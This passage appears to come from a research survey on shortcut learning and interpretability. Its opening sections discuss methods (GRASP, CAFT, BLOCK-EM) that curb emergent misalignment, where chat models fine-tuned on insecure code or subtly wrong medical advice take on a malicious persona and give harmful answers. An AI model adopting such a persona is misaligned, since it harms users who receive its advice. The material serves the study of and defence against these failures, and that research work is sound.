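GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance, or 97% of what fine-tuning had added to the original model. It also scored zero on a looser count that includes incoherent answers, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 59.1%. The test had only eight questions, so the model could still misbehave on others. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give no looser count for CAFT, which suggests that they took its figures from the earlier work. Small differences between the methods may therefore not mean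 much.

In the second experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model learned from 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP cut the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 20 answers to about 4. The model followed the style of the medical data as closely as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same small model on 3,407 human-written financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning, and then tested it on topics such as immigration and gun control. A language model scored each answer 1 for right-leaning, 0 for left-leaning and 0.5 for neither. The average rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 0.397 with GRASP, so GRASP cut the drift by more than half. Both fine-tuned versions scored lower than the original model on the substance of their financial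 advice, with 0.99 out of 5 for GRASP and 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.69 before fine-tuning.

### Removing a concept or only new reliance on it

CAFT prevents the model from using a concept during fine-tuning, even where the concept was useful to the original model. GRASP leaves the concept in the activations and only stops training from strengthening or weakening one pattern in the weights, written uvᵀ. If a weight matrix starts with a component of 5 along uvᵀ, that component stays at about 5. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that GRASP better preserves performance on the task, because the data created a false association and the concept itself may be useful.

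Their own results only partly support this. On the medical data, they also removed GRASP's directions from the activations during training, as CAFT would. That left 1.3% of general answers misaligned, more than GRASP did, but the model followed the medical style better (2.85 out of 5, against 2.28 for GRASP). Removing the directions only after training cut misalignment to 0.3% but did the damage they warn of, with the style score dropping to 1.18 and the model refusing 65 of 800 general questions.

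Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, take a middle course. They select 20 sparse autoencoder features that can both cause and suppress misalignment, and add a penalty to the loss when fine-tuning moves one of them in the harmful direction from its value in the original model. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's current activation, z₀ its activation in the original model and λ the strength of the penalty. A feature at 3 in the original model costs nothing if it stays at 3 or falls, and 4λ if it rises to 5. Over six kinds of bad advice and code, this reduced misalignment by 93% and task performance by about 4%.

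With longer training, however, the misalignment came back. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu restored the original model's activations at the penalised layer, it disappeared again, so the model was apparently carrying the behaviour through other directions in that layer. Penalising newly found features as well kept misalignment lower. With GRASP, misalignment had not returned after three passes through the insecure code, but with the direction taken from labelled answers, it returned after two.

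Nadaf's results suggest the opposite of GRASP's. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in its activations to define a persona subspace. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Removing the persona subspace from the weight gradients instead had no effect (26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the intervention).

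The two methods project the gradient onto different directions, which may explain the conflict. GRASP takes its directions from the weight changes in a fine-tune, while Nadaf takes them from how the model represents a described speaker before fine-tuning. A model may use one set of directions to represent a described persona and another to learn a persona during fine-tuning. Nadaf tested only one model, and nobody has yet compared the two sets of directions in the same model.

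## How strong the evidence is across the cases

The evidence in the nine cases varies widely in strength. Some researchers changed one thing and saw the model's answer change, while others inferred a mechanism from averages or from what a probe could decode.

| Case | Intended computation | What researchers found | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse pictures | Recognise a horse | Reliance on a copyright tag | Attribution maps |
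| Sentence pairs | Judge whether one sentence implies another | Reliance on shared words | Pruning |
| Professions | Tell professors from nurses | Reliance on gender | Sparse autoencoder |
| Addition and subtraction | One procedure for any two numbers | Many narrow rules | Patching single neurons |
| Multiplication | Exact product | Outer digits learned, middle digits not | Probes, comparison with a successful model |
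| Othello | Work out the board, then apply the rules | An internal board and many local rules | Probes, decision trees |
| Rearranged objects | Update the arrangement after every move | Moves combined in rounds, sometimes after a parity count | Probes, patching |
| Multi-step questions | Recall the state, then its capital | Both steps, plus a direct link from city to capital | Transcoder graphs |
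| Fine-tuned chat models | Write insecure code only when asked for code | A malicious persona | Sparse autoencoder |

These are the tests behind the findings, for the main model in each case unless the table names another:

| Case | Causal test | Share explained | New errors predicted? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse pictures | Removing or adding the tag in single pictures | Tag in about a fifth of horse pictures | Yes, a car with the tag | None here; editing CLIP fixed a similar fault |
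| Sentence pairs | Ablating heads | Subnetworks that fail the hard pairs keep 74–76% accuracy on ordinary ones (full model 83%) | No, the hard pairs came first | Counterexamples: 100% on HANS |
| Professions | Ablating 55 features | Match with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0% (chance 50%) | Not tested | Accuracy from 61.9% to 93.1% |
| Addition and subtraction | Ablating neurons by type | Circuit faithfulness 0.96 | Only the effects of ablation | None for these neurons |
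| Multiplication | Replacing input digits | Not measured | No | Added loss: from about 1% to 99% |
| Othello | Editing the internal board | Readable rules for 913 of 2,048 neurons in one layer | Not tested | None needed |
| Rearranged objects | Patching early positions | Not measured | Yes, in the related box task | Partial, in the box task |
| Multi-step questions | Swapping Texas features for California ones | Useful graphs for about a quarter of prompts | Yes, for the invented cosine | None for Claude |
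| Fine-tuned chat models | Adding and subtracting a feature | No single feature matched the full pattern | No, the misbehaviour came first | Misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.0% on eight questions |

The shares can't be ranked because they measure different things. In their review of interpretability methods, Barez and colleagues describe incompatible measures, hand-picked examples and missing baselines as general problems. They propose judging every claim on five points: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the identified parts of the model account for, whether the result holds with a new random seed or a rephrased input, whether those parts cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation.

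The causation criteria include *specificity*, the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. This score depends heavily on which controls are chosen. Removing BERT's head 4.0 reduced performance by 41.3 points on swapped sentences and 0.4 on MNLI, for a specificity of 41.3 / 41.7, or 0.99. If the other three HANS templates also count as controls, specificity drops to 0.39.

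An explanation fitted to known behaviour can easily match that behaviour, so correctly predicting new errors is a harder test. Only three of the nine cases include a clearly successful prediction, and two of those predictions come from side experiments.

### One component and the whole model

An accurate description of one component can still mislead readers about how the whole model works. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this with bracket sequences such as [()], in which each closing bracket must match the last bracket still open. The textbook method adds each opening bracket to the top of a stack and removes it when it is closed. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attended to the last open bracket and so seemed to work this way.

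Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show the stack-like pattern. To compare two models' attention patterns A and B on the same sequence, the researchers used

V = Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²

Across 40 random starting points, V averaged 2.20 for models that received position information and 2.27 for models that didn't. Purely random patterns would give 2.85.

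They also proved that a model can solve the task with *uniform attention*, which gives every earlier token the same weight. A closed pair of brackets doesn't affect what may come next, so the model only needs the contributions of the two brackets to cancel, which the attention pattern alone would not show. In the sequence [(), the round brackets cancel and the square one remains, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be square.

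Cancellation between matched brackets was a better guide to the model's behaviour. Models with more exact cancellation did better on sequences about 16 times as long as those in training, and adding a training loss that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy on these longer sequences.

Looking at one weight matrix can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues proved that, for any single matrix one picks, pruning a large random transformer can produce two models that share that matrix but compute different things. The proof doesn't show that training usually produces such models. Their trained models were also tiny, and V fell to 0.24 when they restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth.

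They say their results don't contradict work that traces whole circuits. Among the nine cases, the warning applies most to the attention tree in the multiplication model, which rests on averaged attention patterns. It applies less to BERT's word-matching heads, because ablating them changed the answers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that researchers still assign particular jobs to attention heads but now more often back this up with causal tests.

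### Patches that open an unused route

Causal tests can mislead too, because a patch may change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. Its three hidden units are

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

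Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch takes the difference between the two runs from h₁ and changes the output through h₂, which is never active in normal use. This can look as if the researcher has found where the network stores the number, even though h₃ has not changed.

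Real models have plenty of room for this. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands a drink to someone, and the model should fill in "Mary". The researchers trained one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream, so that patching along either would make the model act as if the two names were in the other order. The figures show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name.

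| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot normally affect the output, and patching the whole layer made the right answer slightly more likely, so the model doesn't seem to use this layer to pass on the order of the names. In the residual stream, all three patches gave consistent results. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer for such tests because everything the model computes at a position has to pass through it.

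In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed this way of training directions, object to the word "illusion". They regard the effect as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information. They point out that the test in the middle row of the table rejects even h₃, the unit that plainly carries the number. Removing the part that the output ignores turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

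However, that result depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, which they expect to make the problem worse. But the rescaled vector (0, 0.894, 0.447) gives hidden unit values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction passes too, because a network with a single output has only one direction left once the ignored part is removed. So the small network illustrates the effect well, but it can't show whether the test detects it.

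Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence from GPT-2 are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in the model's preference can also be tiny in absolute terms. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it over the other name has halved, but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of nearly 50% from one component still matters, because several components often share a signal and three like this one would change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

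Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names and also found that the MLP layer carried almost no information about the order of the names. The two groups therefore largely agree about what GPT-2 does, but they disagree about what to call a direction that changes the answer even though the layer carries almost no information about that order.

Evidence of a shortcut should show how the model works in normal use, but editing the model's activations can produce effects that wouldn't otherwise occur. This risk is highest when researchers train a direction to have an effect, as in the search for Gemma's arithmetic directions, or push activations far outside their usual range, as in the swap from Texas to California. Pasting a copyright tag onto a photograph avoids the problem because it changes the input without directly editing the activations.

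### Many explanations for one network

Even when a mechanism passes every test, other mechanisms may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate mechanisms. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

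The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answers on their own, and found 85. On average, a circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. An algorithm passed only if swapping those neurons' activations between inputs always changed the output in the way expected under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different placements in the network.

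The ambiguity grew with network size, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Having a network learn several logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

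These counts overstate the problem for some purposes. The same algorithm in different neurons counts as two conflicting explanations, and XOR has only four basic inputs for telling candidates apart. But choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

Several explanations may also be true at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term *overdetermination* for a network that contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, and recommends more varied interventions to tell them apart. In other cases, there is too little data to decide between explanations, so researchers have to limit which ones they consider. *Dead Salmons* warns that the short list of candidates is then an assumption. This applies to the work on rearranged objects, where researchers worked out what results a few possible methods would produce and checked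 which one matched.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found brain activity related to emotion. Researchers have likewise found plausible features, circuits and probe results in neural networks with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the model. Twenty are enough for a basic test, since a result from the original model that is stronger than all twenty has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05.

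The lack of a unique explanation matters less for some claims than for others. Any explanation of the horse classifier has to include the tag, because changing the tag changed the answer. But equally good explanations can differ on whether a language model adds by separate rules or by one procedure. Méloux and colleagues take a similar view of the dispute over patching. They think an explanation that helps people predict and control a model can be useful even if it doesn't describe the mechanism the model normally uses.

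### The model's categories or the researcher's

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to study a network. Researchers can take it apart and ask what each part does, or they can choose concepts in advance and look for parts that match. With the second method, researchers can find only concepts that someone has already thought of, and a poor choice can lead them to miss what the network represents, as happened when the labels "black" and "white" were used to study how OthelloGPT represents the board.

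The arithmetic study combined the two approaches by listing patterns seen in plots of neurons and then matching neurons to the list. The ablation results show that the list reflects something in the model, but not that the model's computation is divided in the same way. A neuron labeled as responding to a range of numbers may equally be following a long wave that peaks over that range, and many neurons' labels changed when the same sum appeared as code or as a word problem.

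Barez and colleagues point out that a network's concepts need not match any category that people can name. A list of heuristics is therefore likely to over-represent rules that fit in a short phrase. The short decision trees for OthelloGPT had the same limitation. Even a complete list of local rules could be describing the separate parts of a parallel algorithm.

### What behavioural tests find first

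Once someone has written a behavioural test, running it takes little effort. Testing a model on HANS means comparing its answers on 30,000 sentence pairs with the right ones, whereas a person has to read and interpret a transcoder graph for each prompt.

In most of the nine cases, researchers knew or suspected the fault before they looked inside the model. McCoy and colleagues suspected the word-overlap shortcut and built HANS to test for it, five years before others located the heads involved. The researchers who removed the gender shortcut had planted it themselves. The multiplication model's wrong middle digits and the chat model's praise of dictators were obvious from the outputs. For rearranged objects, researchers already knew the possible methods from theory, and those who studied Claude's invented cosine had a clear idea of what they would find.

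Internal analysis was the first method to reveal the copyright tag, the padded aeroplane pictures, the narrow rules in arithmetic and Othello, and the mark that a language model puts on objects removed from boxes. The tag is the clearest success, because neither years of use nor the accuracy figures had exposed it. OthelloGPT's A4 rule would be even harder to find from outputs because later layers correct its mistakes, which also means it does little harm. Specialists made these discoveries, however, and in the experiments with planted shortcuts, people who had not been warned seldom rejected a faulty model.

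Barez and colleagues see the greatest need for internal analysis where behavioural tests can't settle a question, such as whether a model lacks some capability. Showing that a model has no shortcut is a similar problem, and present methods are weak at it. Showing this would require a nearly complete account of the model, but Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

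Most methods for finding circuits explain only why a model chose a single token. A malicious persona appears over whole answers, so the main evidence that a repair has worked is still a count of misaligned answers.

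## What such findings change in data and training

Once researchers have found a shortcut, developers can respond in five places. They can correct the training data, add examples, change the loss, edit the trained model, or change the input format or architecture. The repairs from the nine cases and their side experiments are spread over all five:

| Where developers act | Repairs from the cases | What they need |
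|---|---|---|
| Existing data | Reviewing X-ray collections, blurring product photographs | A check that finds the fault |
| Added examples | Counterexamples for HANS, an intermediate task before tracking rearranged objects | Knowledge of the shortcut or of a useful easier task |
| Loss or gradient | The running-sum loss for multiplication, GRASP for chat models | A value to reward or a direction to block |
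| Trained model | SHIFT for professions, ablating the heads that read actors' names | A part that serves mainly the shortcut |
| Input format or architecture | Spaces between digits, writing down the state after every input | Freedom to train again from the start |

### Faulty labels and giveaway punctuation

A probe can reveal a fault in a dataset as well as in a model. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 two-class text datasets. They ran Gemma-2-9B on every text, used a sparse autoencoder to break its last-token activation into features, and trained a small classifier on the features that differed most between the classes. They could then look up what those features respond to.

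The CoLA dataset labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature for ungrammatical text was also active on some sentences labelled grammatical, and many of these contained errors. The researchers then had three large language models vote on whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical. The majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels, nearly twice the 13% disagreement in an earlier check with native speakers. The models can be wrong too, so 25% is only an estimate of the error rate.

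Another dataset contains texts by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated them with an AUC of 0.82, which means that it ranked a random human text and a random ChatGPT text in the right order 82% of the time. But the feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a detector trained on this dataset could do well by checking the last character.

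Neither discovery required sparse autoencoders. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations also picked out mislabelled CoLA sentences. When the researchers ran the regression trained to detect AI text on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues still see some advantages in autoencoder features, because tools for looking them up already exist and the features can separate several giveaways that a single classifier would combine into one score.

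### What preference data reward

Preference data record which of two responses a person preferred. Errors in these data are harder to find because there is often no correct answer to compare with. Developers use the data to train a *reward model*, which scores responses, and then train a language model to get high scores. The language model can therefore learn any habit the raters have.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for such habits in seven datasets. They turned each response into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, subtracted one response's list from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features, about four of them active for any pair. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept the descriptions that matched new pairs. They then fitted

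P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns the sum into a probability. A positive β means that people tended to choose the response with more of the feature, after allowing for length. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in the chance of being preferred (points) |
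|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The raters for Community Alignment probably didn't object to sustainability as such, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Examples suggest that they rejected responses that mentioned it because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, which would be a shortcut.

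On LMArena, where users compare chatbots, the refusal feature identified pairs in which one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other often complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and it did no worse on other subjects.

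This is a large gain for a small change to the data, though the reward model still got more than half of the safety test wrong. The original labels recorded what users preferred, so in swapping them the researchers overruled those preferences rather than correcting errors like those in CoLA.

### Making counterexamples automatically

McCoy and colleagues wrote templates by hand to produce their counterexamples. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, automated a similar step for pictures. Their method starts with a bank of concepts, such as "bed", each illustrated by an image generator. It finds a direction v for every concept in the classifier's activations and sorts the training pictures into clusters. For each cluster j, it computes the gradient Mⱼ of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. The product v·Mⱼ measures how strongly that cluster would push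 the classifier to link the concept with a class. The score

S = variance of v·Mⱼ over the clusters

is high for a concept that helps in some clusters and not in others. Beds help to identify cats only in indoor pictures, whereas the shape of a cat should help everywhere. If "bed" scores high for cats, the method blends pictures of beds into the pictures of dogs, so that a bed no longer points to a cat.

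The method beat the best earlier ones by 7.5% on an object recognition task and 9.6% on a skin-lesion task. It can't help if every cat in the training data is on a bed, because "bed" then varies no more than "cat" does.

Developers can also edit the suspect feature in each training picture and keep the label. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested this on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. Accuracy on the worst group was 74.1% with ordinary training, 94.0% with exact background swaps, and 80.0% with edits made by image-generation tools. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but across the datasets Alavi checked, only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background.

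Editing training images to remove a shortcut can lower accuracy if some edits also change the object being classified but keep its old label. Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, training on pictures with swapped backgrounds. When 5% of the edits also swapped the bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Automatic edits have helped less with sentence pairs. Rewriting MNLI examples in twelve ways raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%. Selecting rewrites based on the model's mistakes did slightly worse than using all twelve. Counterexamples built from the HANS templates had worked far better, but they closely matched the test examples.

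### When a strong shortcut helped

Adding counterexamples makes the shortcut less reliable in the training data. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a task on which adding them until the shortcut carried no information was the worst choice for some models.

The transformers were given five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. For 3, 8, 15, 5 and 6, the sum is 37 and the largest number is 15, so both are odd and the shortcut works. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 7, the sum is again 37, but the largest number is 14, which is even, so the shortcut fails.

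The researchers varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut works and trained each model from 30 random starting points. They counted a run as successful if, at any check during training, the model correctly answered all 2,048 test examples on which the shortcut fails.

| Share of training examples where the shortcut works | Successful runs, one layer and one head | Successful runs, two layers and two heads |
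|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

At 50%, the largest number gives no information about the answer, and the larger model never found the rule. At 90%, the larger model first learned the shortcut and then usually replaced it. The smaller model learned the shortcut and kept it.

To see why, Chou and Hoang compared the gradient from examples where the shortcut works with the gradient from those where it fails. A cosine similarity of −1 means the two gradients push the parameters in exactly opposite directions. In the smaller model at 90%, the similarity was still −0.98 at the end of training. In the larger model, it averaged 0.10 at the end of successful runs and −0.65 at the end of the others.

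Chou and Hoang propose that the model has to learn the shortcut first. Once the shortcut works, the examples that fit it have almost no loss and stop affecting the parameters, so the few that contradict it dominate the gradient. At 90%, the gradient from the contradicting examples in the larger model was about 17 times as strong as the gradient from the examples that fit the shortcut, though this varied widely between runs.

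A strong gradient can't be the whole explanation, though. When training stalls, the total gradients from the two groups roughly cancel, so if one group has nine times as many examples, the other group's average gradient must be about nine times as strong. The ratio was 8.8 in the smaller model, which kept using the shortcut. The end of the conflict isn't enough either, because in the larger model it also ended at 50%, where no run succeeded.

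The first attention head changed along with the answers. At 90%, it gave more attention to larger numbers early in training, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between size and attention. By the end, the correlation had fallen to 0.68 in the larger model, and the head's output encoded whether a number was odd or even. At 50%, the correlation never rose above about 0.3, so there was no strong shortcut to replace.

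Chou and Hoang stress that these measurements are correlations and that they have not intervened on the mechanism to test it. The effect also has limits. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, 21 of the 30 larger models succeeded at 90%, but 15 of them later returned to the shortcut. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the larger model succeeded in all ten runs at 50%. On a harder task with three possible answers, a one-layer model did better than any two-layer model.

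The result shows that a model trained on balanced data can lack an easy way to learn a hard rule. Shuffling the equations in the chains of sums had a similar effect. However, the researchers did not test the usual methods for balancing data, so the result does not justify leaving a shortcut in a medical dataset.

### Right for the right reasons

A developer who knows which part of the input is irrelevant can put that knowledge into the loss. An early version comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). Its loss has three terms:

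L = Σₙ −log pₙ(right class) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the last discourages large parameters θ. In the middle term, x_nd is the value of pixel d in picture n, pₙₖ is the probability of class k, and A_nd is 1 if a person has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. This term penalises the model when a small change to a marked pixel would change its output. With λ₁ = 1,000, the value used in most of the experiments, a derivative of 0.2 adds 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 to the loss at a marked pixel and nothing at an unmarked one.

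Ross and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the square's shade revealed the digit y by the formula 255 − 25y, so a 3 always had a shade of 180. In the test pictures, the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

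Marking pixels takes work, but people may not need to mark many images. On a simpler task with coloured images, 50 marked examples (0.2% of the dataset) were enough to switch the model to another rule, as long as every training step included some of them.

The researchers also tried a version for developers who don't know what to mark. They trained a network, marked the pixels with the largest gradients automatically, and trained a second network that had to avoid them. On the digits with squares, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained on digits without squares. A person still has to judge which of the resulting networks uses the right rule.

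More recent losses often use whole edits instead of tiny changes to pixels. Alavi's adds

μ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(Tx))

where Tx is the picture x with, for example, a new background. The term is zero if the prediction stays the same, and μ sets its weight. It measures what happens when the background really changes, but it also makes bad edits more harmful. When 10% of the edits in the watermarked bird pictures also swapped the bird, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with this term and 96.9% without it.

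### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier may have learned the intended features and simply give them too little weight. Suppose that its last layer computes

score for "waterbird" = w₁ · bird + w₂ · background

where each feature is 1 for water and −1 for land. With weights of 1 and 3, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the classifier answers "landbird". With weights of 1 and 0, it scores 1, and the classifier is right without any change to its earlier layers.

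Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that real networks are often in this situation. They trained networks on bird pictures with different shares of birds on their usual background, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey (worst-group accuracy in %):

| Training birds on their usual background | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
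|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background could recognise the birds almost perfectly once the background was gone.

The repair is to discard the last layer and train a new one on a small dataset in which the shortcut doesn't work. In effect, this trains a probe for the intended label and makes it part of the model. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. The gains on text were smaller. On MNLI, where negation words wrongly suggest a contradiction, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

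Retraining the last layer fails when the earlier layers haven't learned the intended features. Kirichenko and colleagues found this with pictures of a handwritten digit above a car or truck. The digit always matched the label in training and was much easier to recognise than the vehicle, and a new last layer distinguished cars from trucks poorly.

Alavi's later results show the same contrast. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy on the watermarked birds from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. A network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, reached only 19.0% with a new last layer and 71.3% with full retraining. Looking inside the model can therefore help a developer choose a repair, because a new last layer can't use the intended feature if a probe can't find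 it.

### A reward model with readable features

Developers can build a sparse autoencoder into a model instead of using one to analyse the finished model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this for a reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. The autoencoder converts the language model's activations into sparse features, and the reward model computes its score from those features alone. A developer can see which features raised a response's score and adjust their influence. Zhang and colleagues report better alignment results than with conventional reward models. However, if the features are named inaccurately, the explanation of the score will be inaccurate too.

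### One shortcut removed, another exposed

Most of these methods were first tested on data with a single known shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when there are several. They built UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures.

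They also found a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the centre, and attribution maps showed that a standard network, ResNet-50, focused on it. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test picture, the network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP's accuracy on cartons also rose, by 12 to 16 points.

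On both datasets, many methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut did worse on another. Li and colleagues proposed a method that handles several shortcuts together, but developers have to know the types of shortcut beforehand.

Alavi explains part of the effect with a simple linear model, in which a picture is classified correctly if

strength of the intended feature + strengths of the helpful shortcuts − strengths of the misleading shortcuts > 0

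Suppose that the intended feature has a strength of 1 and that the background and the watermark each have a strength of 2. If the background favors the right answer and the watermark favors the wrong one, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the model answers correctly. After a repair removes the background's influence, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and the model answers incorrectly. The model relies on the watermark as much as before, but the background no longer cancels the watermark's effect. For pictures in which both favor the wrong answer, the repair improves the total from −3 to −1, although the answer is still wrong.

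The watermarked bird pictures followed this pattern (accuracy in %):

| Training | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background edited | 93.5 | Not given | 93.4 |
| Watermark edited | Not given | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both edited | Not given | Not given | 98.2 |

A partial repair can be worthwhile and still harm some groups, so developers need to check every group they can identify. When the cat and dog pictures had eight artificial shortcuts, editing only four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

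Several shortcuts can also hide one another. If a researcher changes one of eight, the other seven usually keep the answer the same. In three of five runs, searching for changed answers found no shortcuts, whereas measuring the change in the model's score found all eight. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also reports that most tests of a repair check only for known shortcuts, and that researchers rarely compare methods with similar ones developed under other names.

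### Training against the measurement

Training with a loss that penalises a sign of the shortcut can make the model stop using the shortcut, or keep using it in a form that the penalty doesn't measure. In the second case, the measurement also stops being useful for finding the fault.

The gradient penalty can miss a shortcut because gradients measure only the effect of tiny changes to the input. Suppose a network answers "7" whenever the grey square is darker than 100 and ignores its exact shade. At a shade of 80, a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though lightening the square to 120 would change the answer. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the point where the answer changes.

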